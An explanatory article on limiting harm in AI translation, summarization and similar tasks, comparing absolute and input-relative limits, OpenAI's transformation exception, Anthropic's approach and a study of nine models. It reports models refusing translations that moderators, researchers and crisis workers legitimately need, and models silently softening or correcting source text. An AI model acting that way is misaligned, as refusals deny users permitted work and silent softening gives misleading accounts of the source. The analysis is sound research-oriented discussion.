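# Input-relative harm limits for translation, summarization and other transformation tasks

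## Transformation tasks and two ways to limit their harm

People often ask language models to translate a letter, transcribe a meeting or restructure a program. In a **transformation task** like these, the output should keep the content of a **source** (the text, audio or code that the user supplies) but change its form, such as its language, length, wording, medium or code structure. Developers can limit the harm in such outputs in two ways. An **absolute limit** forbids any output above a fixed level of harm, whatever the source contained. An **input-relative limit** forbids any output that is more harmful than its source, or one that exceeds the source's harm by more than a set margin.

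Two invented cases show how far these limits can diverge. In the first, a moderator on an English-language forum receives a complaint about a message in Spanish, which they can't read, and asks a model for an exact translation. The translation reads, "I know which school your daughter goes to, and on Friday I'll be at the gate." The moderator needs the full threat to decide whether to ban the sender and call the police. In the second, an office manager writes to a branch abroad that a new colleague is slow to warm to people, but the translation describes the colleague as slow-witted.

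Suppose a classifier gives every text a **harm score** between 0 and 1. (Word lists, language models and human raters can also assign such scores, with a separate score for each category of harm, such as insults, weapon instructions or security holes in code.) The threat scores 0.9 in both Spanish and English. The note about the colleague scores 0 in the original and 0.3 in translation. Under an absolute limit of 0.5, the system withholds the threat, even though the moderator wanted it, and delivers the unwanted insult. An input-relative limit with a margin of 0.1 lets the score rise by at most 0.1 from input to output, so the system delivers the threat and withholds the insult.

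No absolute limit can allow the wanted output and block the unwanted one, because the wanted output scores higher. A limit of 0.2 would block the insult, but it would also block the faithful translation of any moderately rude email. Raising the limit to 0.95 would let the threat through, along with nearly anything the system might invent.

The rise of 0.3 measures **added harm**, which is harm in the output that is not in the source. Measuring a rise requires a **baseline** to compare the output's harm against. In both cases the baseline is the source itself. It could also be what the moderator would have had without the model, such as a rough version produced in an hour with a dictionary.

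Both limits miss **softening**, which is removing or weakening harmful content that the source contains, so that the output misreports it. If the model renders the threat as "I often pass your daughter's school, so perhaps we'll meet on Friday", the score falls, the output passes, and the moderator closes the complaint. The translation has lost **faithfulness**, the degree to which an output says what its source says, with nothing added, dropped or changed. An input-relative limit protects faithfulness only against harmful additions. Similarly, in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) defined added toxicity as toxicity that the translation introduces, and left deleted toxicity outside the definition.

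An input-relative limit alone would let a model translate working instructions for a nerve agent, since a faithful translation adds nothing to them. Developers can therefore add a **hard ceiling**, an absolute limit for the gravest categories of harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, used an input-relative limit that let models transform sensitive material from the user so long as they added no new disallowed content.

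### Where the content comes from

A request for a ghost story or an explanation of inflation supplies no source to transform, so an input-relative limit can't be applied to it. Such open generation differs from transformation in where the output's content comes from. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a paper on how models choose their next words, used the term "directed generation" for tasks whose output is a constrained transformation of the input. In open-ended generation, the input only narrows down what could plausibly come next. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) compared tasks by how much information the input provides. The input to a translation provides the complete meaning of the output, the input to a summary provides more than the output needs, and the input to a story provides less. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021)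 similarly sorted tasks by whether the information shrinks, stays the same or grows between input and output.

The important quantity for a harm limit is how much the model must add, because the source cannot account for what the model adds. The table lists tasks roughly from least to most added content.

| Task | What the source settles | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | All the words and figures | Layout |
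| Transcription | The words that people spoke | Spelling, punctuation, guesses where the sound is unclear |
| Translation | The meaning | Every word of the new text, and details that the new language demands, such as "he" or "she" |
| Paraphrase | The meaning | New wording, and with it tone |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | The program's behavior | Structure, names, sometimes calls to other software |
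| Summary | The available facts | The choice of facts, their emphasis and the links between them |
| "Extend this text" | The topic and the starting point | New content |

The order is only approximate. Copying three sentences into a summary requires less of a model than translating a poem. Only the last row doesn't meet the definition of a transformation task, because an extension must add content that isn't in the source.

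Everyday requests often blur that boundary. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran their experiments, described translation and paraphrase as tasks that preserve meaning. Its entry for correction asked only for "an improved version of the text", which can cover many kinds of change. Asked to correct a recipe for explosives, a model might fix only the commas, which transforms the recipe, or it might fix a wrong quantity, which contributes to it. Because the same request can lead to either result, classifying the task requires checking the output as well as the request.

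One experiment gives some idea of how much models take from the source. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, had an uncensored model write harmful passages and kept 1,357 of them. They combined each passage with nine ordinary tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine language models. A moderation classifier flagged the harmful outputs, and another model graded each of these from 1 to 5 for groundedness, meaning how much of its content came from the passage. Translation, polishing and summarizing all averaged about 4.9 or higher, while writing something new on the passage's topic averaged 3.2.

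Extension averaged 4.8, surprisingly close to translation for a task that calls for new content. This may be partly because the researchers graded only flagged outputs, and the classifier is more likely to flag an extension that repeats much of a harmful passage than one that departs from it. The average also varied by model, with extensions by GPT-5.2, one of the two newest commercial models in the test, averaging 4.1.

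The same experiment shows how the choice of limit affects which tasks appear most harmful. Averaged over the nine models, 51% of the passages led to a flagged output when the task was translation, 27% when it was extension and 7% when it was topic writing. The classifier judged each output alone, which is an absolute standard, so even a perfectly faithful translation of a harmful passage counts as a harmful response, and translation looks like the most dangerous of the nine tasks. With the source as the baseline, most of those translations would probably add little or no harm, because they kept closely to the passage. Topic writing produced far fewer flagged outputs, but a larger share of the harm in them came from the models themselves.

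### Refusal training and output filters

Developers can enforce a limit inside the model, through training, or outside it, with a filter. Refusal training usually rewards the model for refusing requests that seem to have a harmful purpose and for helping fully with the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that the result can be brittle. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave detailed figures for igniting a pyrotechnic compound when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same figures when the wording was more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the emphasis from the user's intent to the answer, reducing the reward more for more severe violations of a written content policy. Scoring the answer does not by itself make the limit input-relative, because a translated threat may still count as a violation,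 depending on how the policy treats text the user supplied.

An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model has written before the user receives it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two freely downloadable filter models, explained that traditional classifiers learn from thousands of hand-picked examples of safe and unsafe content. The newer models instead take a written policy and the content to classify, which can be a single message or a whole conversation. If a filter receives only the output, it can apply only an absolute limit, because it has no source to compare the output with.

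Translation refusals already affect content moderation. Labeled examples of abuse are scarce in many languages, so one way to find abusive posts is to translate all posts into English and run an English classifier on them. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, found that when no classifier trained on similar data was available, the best such combination beat classifiers working in the original language in 13 of 16 languages. But when Llama 3.1, a small model with ordinary safety training, did the translating, it refused to translate some of the toxic posts that moderators need to find. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language. The researchers also checked a sample of the refused posts by hand and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

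Llama 3, a close relative of that model, was the safest of the nine in the experiment by Chu and colleagues, with flagged outputs in 4% of cases across all tasks. Qwen3, a newer open model, produced flagged translations of 96% of the passages. A moderation team that needs a translator might well choose Qwen3, even though developers applying an absolute limit would try to make Qwen3 more like Llama 3.

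### Harm by mistake and harm on purpose

The two opening cases illustrate different problems. The slow-witted colleague is an accidental error, and real systems have made worse ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues used a 2022 translation model to translate over 470,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The Catalan version of "Hi! I'm a gangly child" replaced "gangly" with a vulgar insult, roughly "bastard". The French version of "I love being chubby" contained an obscene word that corresponded to nothing in the English. Using word lists, they found no toxic terms in the English sentences but found them in up to 5% of the translations, depending on the language.

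In the other problem, the material the user supplies is already harmful. Chu and colleagues distinguish a harmful task, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, from a harmless task, such as translation, applied to harmful material. Safety training has mostly dealt with harmful tasks. OpenAI drew a related distinction in its 2025 Model Spec, which listed execution errors and harmful instructions as separate risks. The company reorganized the document in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new list still separates failures that originate with the model from harmful instructions by users or developers, and adds manipulation by third parties.

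Some people who bring harmful material on purpose have bad intentions, like a recruiter for an extremist group who wants a pamphlet translated, and others don't, like the moderator. An input-relative limit gives both the same answer because it depends on the input and output texts, not on the person.

The limit therefore needs a different defense for each problem. It prohibits the model from adding harm by accident. Hardly anyone would defend an accidental insult, but it can be hard to detect. When users supply harmful material on purpose, the limit permits the model to transform it, on the assumption that transforming a text does little harm of its own, which some people dispute. Both problems can occur in a single output. For example, a user might ask for a translation of bomb-making instructions that contain a mistake, and the model, trying to produce a sensible text, might correct the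 mistake without saying so. Only the translation would then describe a working bomb, but a word-list check would detect no added harm because both texts contain the same dangerous terms.

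## What developers' written rules allow

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from correcting a mistake in bomb-making instructions while translating them (OpenAI, 2025). Most of the surrounding rules listed kinds of content that models should not write. This rule was part of what OpenAI called the transformation exception, which let models work on such content when the user supplied it.

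### The exception, clause by clause

OpenAI told models to comply with these requests, so an unnecessary refusal broke the rule, as did an unwanted addition. Its examples of permitted tasks were translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. Classifying isn't a transformation task, because its output is a label, but content moderators need it for the same material. Transcription and refactoring weren't listed, but OpenAI probably didn't mean to exclude them, since the list only gave examples.

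The main condition was that the output contain only material from the user's input. Models could not add disallowed content or refine dangerous details. If a pasted recipe for an explosive calls for "some" of an ingredient, naming another ingredient adds content, while replacing "some" with a weight refines a detail. In effect, the margin for added harm was zero, though OpenAI defined the limit by content rather than by harm scores.

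Models also could not create or infer missing parts of disallowed material. Suppose a user photographs a page of the recipe and a stain hides one quantity. A model that knows chemistry might work out the number from the rest of the page, but under this clause it should leave a gap. The rules also prohibited clarifying or correcting instructions meant for harmful or illegal activities.

Material qualified only if the user included it directly. An attached file counted as included. A user who pasted in a dangerous manual could get a translation, but a user who gave its title or a link could not, even if the link was public. The distinction makes some sense, because a user who pastes a text already has it, while fetching a text may give them something new.

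The exception applied only to information, not actions. If a user pastes a script that wipes a company's servers, a model might reformat it but should not run it. OpenAI explicitly rejected the idea that a prohibited action becomes acceptable when described as a "translation" of the user's text.

All other policies stayed in force, including one under which models should refuse help once a user revealed an illegal purpose, even if they would have given the same information in another context. That partly separates the extremist recruiter from the forum moderator, whom a pure input-relative limit treats alike. A model should refuse a recruiter who announces the plan, but one who keeps quiet would probably get the translation, because OpenAI also told models to assume good intentions and not to ask about intent when deciding whether to refuse. Good intentions didn't widen the exception, so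 a toxicologist could have the model summarize a pasted synthesis but not supply a missing step.

The exception did not mention softening. A separate rule covered softening caused by local law. If the law required a model to leave something out, the model had to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why.

OpenAI justified the exception with the **existing-access argument**, the claim that transforming a text adds little risk because the user already has it. It added that many simpler tools can translate, encode or check spelling, and that content moderation depends on such work. It also told models to assume that users had the right to share what they supplied. OpenAI conceded that models often lack the context to recognize misuse, so it reserved the option to block requests or monitor unusual activity outside the model. Users who break or circumvent OpenAI's rules may lose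 access under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20.

### The two worked examples

In one of OpenAI's two examples, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German, and the model should simply translate the question. In the other, a user attaches an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet file with only the names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it. OpenAI marked a refusal as a violation in both examples.

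The cannabis example is an easy case because the sentence contains no instructions and a traveler might well ask it to avoid breaking the law. The example is mainly meant to keep models from reacting to a single word.

The alumni directory is a better test, because OpenAI otherwise told models not to disclose private information about people, even if it was available online. In another of the Spec's examples, the model should decline when a user asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and other details of everyone at a company. The directory example differs because the user already had the data.

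The finished spreadsheet contains less information than the directory, so it passes any test that compares their content. It may still be easier to misuse, since a scammer could load it straight into software that sends text messages. The exception did not address harm from a more convenient format.

### Editing one ambiguous sentence

Both examples are warnings against refusing too much, and neither shows a model adding too much. The limit on adding is hardest to draw for grammar correction, because models are allowed to improve the grammar of harmful instructions but not to clarify them.

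Suppose a user pastes a recipe for an explosive and asks the model to fix the grammar. One sentence reads, "Add the liquid to the powder once it have cooled." A reader can't tell whether the liquid, the powder or both must cool. The model could make any of these edits:

- "Once it has cooled" repairs the verb and leaves open whether "it" means the liquid or the powder.
- "Once they have cooled" is just as grammatical, but it tells the reader to cool both.
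- "Once the liquid has cooled" removes the doubt entirely.

Only the edit to "it has cooled" fits the exception, and even that one isn't perfectly neutral, because the faulty "have" hinted that both substances must cool. OpenAI gave no test for such cases, but its wording implies that an edit is unacceptable if it lets a reader carry out a step they couldn't carry out before. By that test "it has cooled" is acceptable, since the reader still doesn't know what to cool.

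When no edit passes, the model should probably leave the sentence unchanged. The exception and the ban on dangerous instructions were both root-level rules, which neither developers nor users could override, and OpenAI told models to default to inaction when two such rules conflict. In a harmless text such as a custard recipe, though, the model could pick the sensible reading, because the ban on clarifying covered only instructions meant for harmful or illegal activities.

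Translation makes the problem worse. In German the word for liquid is feminine and the word for powder is neuter, so a translator who keeps the pronoun must write "sie" for the liquid or "es" for the powder. Translating the step then requires a clarification that the exception doesn't allow, even though it allows translation. A model can sometimes avoid the choice by rephrasing the step as "after cooling". It could also add a note that the original is ambiguous, but the note would show the user where the recipe needs fixing.

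### Three tiers of content

The exception's scope depended on the kind of content. OpenAI sorted disallowed content into three tiers, and the exception did not cover one of them at all. In the table, an **information hazard** is true information that may cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads, such as detailed steps for making a weapon.

| Tier | What it covered | Could a model write it in a suitable context? | Could a model transform the user's copy? |
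|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Information hazards, private data, protected creative works, political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups | No | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore, and probably extremist and hateful material | Yes, for example in news, history or education | Yes |

OpenAI's rules on extremism and hate fit its sensitive tier much better than its restricted one. OpenAI named only erotica and gore when it introduced the sensitive tier, but it put the extremism and hate rules under the same heading. Both rules also allowed factual or educational discussion, and restricted content had no such allowance. A historian could therefore have a racist leaflet translated.

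The exception for transformation tasks is less comfortable when the text is a terrorist group's recruitment pamphlet. OpenAI told models not to create content that aids violent extremist agendas, and gave writing such a pamphlet as an example of what to refuse, even with a disclaimer. Translating an existing pamphlet may also aid the group by reaching people who could not read the original. Yet the exception applied even to output that OpenAI would ordinarily disallow, so as written it covered the translation unless the user revealed an illegal purpose.

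The tiers also set a surprisingly narrow absolute limit, since sexual content involving minors was the only material a model could never transform. Instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons counted as information hazards, which belonged to the restricted tier. Read literally, the exception let a model translate those instructions if a user pasted them in.

Other parts of the Spec support refusal. In its opening principles, OpenAI committed to never letting its models facilitate the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and it could block such requests before they reached the model. But if OpenAI wanted the models themselves to enforce an absolute limit on weapons instructions, the tiers were the obvious place to include it.

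### When another language counts as a disguise

One rule in the same document seems to contradict the exception. OpenAI treated disallowed content in disguise as equivalent to the content itself, and its examples of disguise were text written backward, in cipher or in another language. Translating and encoding, two tasks the exception permitted, produce text in these forms.

The rules are consistent if the disguise rule determines whether an output counts as disallowed and the exception determines whether a model may produce it anyway. A bomb recipe counts as disallowed in Zulu as well as in English, so a user can't obtain one by asking for the answer in Zulu. Whether the exception applies depends on whether the user supplied the recipe, so the same Zulu text could be a violation in one conversation and the correct response in another.

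The exception is harder to apply when the user can't read the source text. For example, a user might paste in enciphered instructions and ask the model to decode them. OpenAI listed encoding but not decoding. The wording of the exception still seems to allow decoding, because the user included the text directly and a correct decoding adds nothing to the message. But the argument that the user already has access to the information is much weaker here, because they can't understand the text they have. The same is true of a manual in a language the user doesn't understand.

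### From the first draft to October 2026

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. It intended researchers and data labelers, who prepare training examples, to use the draft as guidelines. The rules listed in *Introducing the Model Spec* included separate entries for information hazards, creators' rights, privacy and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content.

By February 2025, OpenAI had sorted these subjects into tiers. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that month's version already banned transformations of prohibited content and allowed transformations of restricted content. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the new version covered every reason it intended for models to refuse. By that account, a model should have provided a translation unless the spec listed a reason to refuse.

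OpenAI revised the document several more times. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, mentions an update in April 2025. The version with the wording discussed above followed in October. An update on August 18, 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also mention smaller edits without describing them.

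OpenAI then reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026, and whether the transformation exception survived is unconfirmed. Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new texts gives some reason to expect that it did, since he found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red-line principles unchanged. But he also found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, and a small change of wording could matter a great deal to a clause about correcting and clarifying. The October 2025 text is a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, but anyone quoting it as the company's current rule would need to check it first.

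Some of the reported changes would affect the exception even if its wording stayed the same. Under the new Spec's account of minimizing harm, as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A model that follows this rule may sometimes refuse to produce a faithful translation because of who is likely to read it. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI kept firm limits only where people need protection and left most rules as defaults that users and developers can change.

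Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information when it explains what root-level rules are for. This could make the alumni directory a harder case than it was in 2025, although the user would still receive only their own data.

Written permission doesn't guarantee that a model will do the task. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that people can only learn how closely the models follow it by using them.

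### Anthropic's comparison with what is already available

Anthropic approaches the same requests differently. Its constitution, a January 2026 document, sets out how its Claude models should act and why. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh, among other things, how much its help adds beyond what is already available.

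Both standards are relative, but they use different baselines. OpenAI's exception compares the output with the text the user supplied, while Anthropic's consideration compares what happens if Claude helps with what happens if it doesn't. When a user pastes English text and asks for a Spanish translation, the two comparisons will usually give the same result, because free tools can produce a decent one.

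Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's exception differ when few other tools can do the task well. If no other tool handles the target language well, a faithful translation gives the user something they could not easily have had, even though it adds nothing to the source. Under Anthropic's approach, that would count against translating a dangerous manual, while OpenAI's exception applies equally to every language. They also differ when a user asks about a widely published text by its title. OpenAI's exception doesn't apply because the user hasn't included the text. Under Anthropic's approach, the text's availability would count in favor of helping, though other considerations could still outweigh it.

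OpenAI's version is easier to check because an auditor needs only the source and the output. Anthropic's requires an estimate of what the user could have found or produced without Claude, and that estimate will change as other tools improve.

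## Whether a model should process harmful text at all

OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's comparison with what is already available both assume that transforming a harmful text usually does less damage than writing one. The existing-access argument gives the reasons:

1. The user already has the text.
2. Other tools could transform it.
3. Many people have legitimate reasons to ask.
4. So a model that does the task adds little risk, and refusing would cost more than it prevents.

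The first two premises support the claim that the risk is small. The third is mostly about what is lost by refusing, though it also implies that any given request is less likely to be malicious.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fails for users who can't read the text they have. Users who can read it learn nothing from a translation, but they probably want it for other people, whom the premise doesn't cover. Chu and colleagues raise this objection with a text about ways to bully someone. Translating it from English into French may cause harm in French-speaking communities, even if the user could already read the English.

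Translation nearly always gives someone content they couldn't read before, since people who can read the original rarely need a translation. Formatting and grammar correction don't have this effect. Summarizing falls in between, because a user could read a 400-page manual but might never find the page that matters.

The second premise is also weaker for tasks that require more skill. Any text editor can reformat a recipe, but good technical translation into a less common language is much harder to find. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a freely downloadable multilingual classifier for harmful text, reports that weak models sometimes repeat the same text over and over instead of translating. One provider's Yoruba output had over 27% repetition.

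The premise also depends on what other developers do. If every company permits a task because the others do, the premise is true only because nobody has refused. Freely downloadable models weaken this objection, because no company can withdraw them. In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security firm Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argued that these models had closed most of the reasoning gap with the leading commercial ones. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them.

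But if anyone can get the same translation elsewhere in a minute, refusing hardly slows either a criminal or a moderator. The second premise favors helping only if legitimate users find it harder to switch tools than malicious users do.

As for the third premise, the balance of users depends on the material. The people who want a threatening message translated are probably mostly recipients, relatives, moderators and police. Far fewer people have a good reason to want a nerve-agent synthesis translated, and a single malicious user could kill thousands. When the possible harm is that large, having mostly legitimate users isn't enough to justify the translation. The argument is fairly convincing for insults, threats and propaganda, but there is still a strong case for a hard ceiling on the gravest material.

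### The professional who stops

Chu and colleagues argue that a conscientious human translator would stop if a client handed them a manual for making weapons, even though the client already has the manual and could hire someone else. Few people accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse from an accomplice. Nor is it an excuse that the translator added nothing, because an accurate translation is exactly what the client needs. Unlike a photocopier, a language model can often recognize a weapons manual when asked. On this view, a model should judge the material as well as the task, and Chu and colleagues call the failure to do so "in-content harm risk".

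The passages in their experiment covered ten categories of content that OpenAI's policies restrict. The researchers used the uncensored model to help write 50 questions for each category and to answer each question five times. They kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. Two people checked 400 of these and judged them all harmful. The same classifier labeled the nine models' responses, and its labels matched human judgments on about 81% of a sample of 600.

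The table shows how often each task led to a flagged response, averaged over the models, and how closely those responses kept to the passage.

| Task | Share of passages with a flagged response | Groundedness of flagged responses (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Chinese | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Summary | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Explanation with examples | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Story based on the passage | 32.5% | 4.75 |
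| Polishing | 31.9% | 4.94 |
| Extension | 26.8% | 4.84 |
| Advice on spreading the content | 14.5% | 4.65 |
| New posts in the passage's style | 9.5% | 3.02 |
| New posts on its topic | 7.1% | 3.19 |

The models differed even more than the tasks. Across all nine tasks, Llama 3 had the lowest rate, 4.3%, followed by Llama 2 at 8.7% and Gemma at 11.8%. The rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 44% for Qwen3. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had a rate of 21.7%, so newer models weren't reliably more cautious.

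The kind of content also mattered, with a passage of graphic violence leading to flagged responses on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful passage. The researchers also rewrote 184 real 4chan posts with an uncensored model and found no significant difference between the real and rewritten versions. They warned that actual requests may differ from theirs in tone, context and purpose, so the rates don't estimate how often flagged responses occur in practice.

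The choice of categories limits what the study can show about the conscientious translator. The ten categories cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none is specifically for weapons instructions. The study therefore hardly tests weapons manuals, where the case for stopping is strongest. These manuals are the paper's leading example of what a professional would refuse, and its opening illustration is a translated guide to building nuclear bombs.

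Another category, however, favors translating harmful text. In 136 of the passages, the speaker describes harming themselves or intending to. A relative or crisis worker who receives such a message in an unfamiliar language needs an exact translation quickly, but in the study, refusing to translate it would count as the safe response.

### The same results under two limits

The flagged translations all fail an absolute limit, but their high groundedness suggests that most would pass an input-relative one. Groundedness is only a rough guide to added harm, though. A small language model assigned the scores, and a response can stay close to its source while making the harm worse. For example, a translation could score close to 5 even if it silently corrected one quantity in a recipe. The advice on spreading the content is a clearer example. The prompt called for concrete suggestions on how to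 bring each point of the passage to the public, which is new help with a harmful aim, yet the flagged responses still averaged 4.65 for groundedness.

The unflagged responses are also ambiguous, because a model may have refused or softened the passage enough that the classifier didn't flag it. Chu and colleagues saw models decline to translate the original and offer "a more polite version" instead. Some of those versions were still harmful. A harmless version would have counted as a success, even though it would have misled a moderator who relied on it to understand the original message. Llama 3's low rate therefore doesn't show how often it gave users an accurate translation.

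Chu and colleagues treat the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 as a sign that safety doesn't always improve with new versions. But OpenAI had written its transformation exception before it released GPT-5.2, so some of the rise may be intended behavior.

In a smaller experiment, Chu and colleagues asked six of the models to translate 94 hateful passages, with or without an instruction to check the material first. With the instruction, five models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 28%. The researchers concluded that models can recognize harmful material but don't always use that ability, and that a model that isn't told to check may become an "unwitting accomplice".

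However, all 94 passages were harmful, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction made the models better at recognizing harm or just more likely to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the latter. It reports that standing instructions changed models' general readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the instructions it lists comes close to an input-relative limit. It tells the model to carry out the transformation but to stay general, or decline that part, if the transformation "would add harmful detail". Because this kind of check applies to what the transformation changes, it doesn't require the model to refuse every unpleasant text.

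### What translators' codes require

Chu and colleagues cite the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) to support their picture of the conscientious professional. They say it requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapons production. IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* is much vaguer. It forbids members to take part in practices that might favor actions against the public interest, the law or the profession. A translator could reasonably apply that clause to a weapons manual, but the code doesn't mention weapons or harmful texts.

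The code also does not support the paper's claim that a moral person would report the material. Its only reporting duty concerns colleagues who damage the profession. It requires members to keep a client's material confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or circumstances make disclosure unavoidable.

McDonough Dolmaya (2011), in *Moral ambiguity*, compared 17 codes from translators' associations in 15 countries and their international federation. All 17 required confidentiality and competence, but only five prohibited work that might serve illegal or immoral purposes. These five clauses concern what the client will do with the translation, so a disturbing text alone doesn't trigger them. Only one code discussed whether translators should ask about a client's motives, and it didn't require them to. Only two codes, one of them from Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting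 (ITI), required members to inform the authorities or the association. Under ITI's current *Code of Professional Conduct*, members must keep client information confidential unless the law requires them to disclose it.

Many codes are firmer about accuracy. The first duty in the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) is to convey meaning faithfully, accurately and impartially. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators' *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) says that translators aren't responsible for what their clients communicate, but must transfer it completely and accurately, without softening or strengthening the message. Members whose beliefs would make them partial should turn the job down or offer to withdraw.

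Courts leave interpreters even less freedom. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require interpreters to keep the same level of language and to alter, omit or add nothing. If a witness repeats a death threat full of obscenities, the interpreter must translate the obscenities too. Under a code for court interpreters published by Fairfax County, Virginia, the aim is to put people, as far as possible, in the position they would be in without a language barrier. This aim conflicts with the first premise of the existing-access argument, because people in the courtroom who need the interpreter don't yet have access to what the witness said.

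The codes separate accepting a job from carrying it out. A translator may decline work because of its purpose, but once the work is under way, the translator should neither add harm nor remove it. OpenAI makes an exception for transformation tasks but has a rule against helping users who reveal illegal plans. This combination is closer to the codes' approach than a duty to stop at harmful content would be. Unlike an input-relative limit, the codes also forbid softening the text.

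The comparison with people also has limits, because the duty to render everything makes most sense where someone else is watching for misuse. A court interpreter works in front of a judge, who decides what to do about the threat once everyone has understood it. A commercial translator often knows who the client is. A model receives pasted text from strangers, on a scale no translator could match, and usually can't find out how its output is used.

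### What the Mehanna case decided

Chu and colleagues also cite the prosecution of Tarek Mehanna, an American who translated extremist material, as proof that handling harmful texts can lead to legal liability. The case supports this less than it seems to, because Mehanna did more than translate. The appeal decision, *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* (Selya, 2013), describes two groups of activities. In 2004, Mehanna flew to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp, but found none. From 2005, he translated Arabic material into English, including some from al-Qaeda, for at-Tibyan, a website for al-Qaeda sympathizers.

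A jury convicted Mehanna on all seven counts. Three of them concerned material support, a crime that includes providing services or people to a terrorist organization. Prosecutors based these counts on the Yemen trip and offered the translations as an alternative basis. A fourth count, conspiracy to kill people abroad, depended on the trip alone. Verrilli, Carlin and Palmer report in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's later Supreme Court filing, that this fourth count carried the longest sentence, 210 months. The material-support counts carried 180 months each, to run at the same time.

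The trial judge told the jury that promoting a terrorist group's goals breaks the material-support law only if the person acts in coordination with the group or at its direction, not entirely independently. The appeal court approved those instructions but did not decide whether Mehanna's translations met the standard. The evidence about Yemen was enough to uphold the convictions, so Selya wrote that the court had "no occasion to examine the factual sufficiency" of the evidence on the translations.

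The two sides disagree about that evidence. Verrilli and colleagues said that al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq had asked at-Tibyan for translations, that Mehanna knew this, and that he translated one al-Qaeda video before its release. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)* described the central items as a religious text and subtitles for a publicly available video. By its account, Mehanna did not make them at a terrorist group's request or give them to one.

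A commentary in Lawfare argued that the decision still offers guidance on free speech, because the court had to find the instructions on translation adequate. But coordination remained hard to define. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Wright* (2019), the same appeal court later overturned a conviction for conspiring to support the Islamic State group because the jury had received a faulty definition of "coordination".

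Under the instructions in Mehanna's case, whether a translation is a crime depends on the translator's relationship with the group. A scholar working alone and a member of the group's media team could produce the same English text, and only the second would be committing this crime. Neither an absolute nor an input-relative limit can distinguish between them. The case also shows that the first premise is incomplete. Mehanna could already read the Arabic, so translating it gave him no new access, but it did give his English readers access.

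### Who pays for refusals

Chu and colleagues say that excessive refusal does not occur in their experiment, because the passages are too severe to appear even in an educational text. That may be true of the passages on their own, but they overlook people who need to understand severe material because it is severe.

Content moderators are the clearest example, and *Translate, then Detect* warned that refusals can severely limit how many posts moderators can screen. The size of the problem is hard to measure. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, all the German and Thai responses that their software had marked as refusals were refusals, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were. The further training that reduced refusals could also make toxicity detection less accurate in languages with little training data.

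Researchers who build safety tools have the same difficulty. The developers of HaloGuard needed harmful examples in many languages, so they asked models to translate English ones. One model refused in Swahili, and their software, which checked for English refusal phrases, accepted the reply as a harmless example. They then added a detector that works on meaning, and a second model to reject translations that softened or summarized the original request. In Amharic, the second model rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal detector and human reviewers had confirmed as accurate. Refusals and softened translations can thus damage the data used to train safety filters, and they are hard to detect in some languages.

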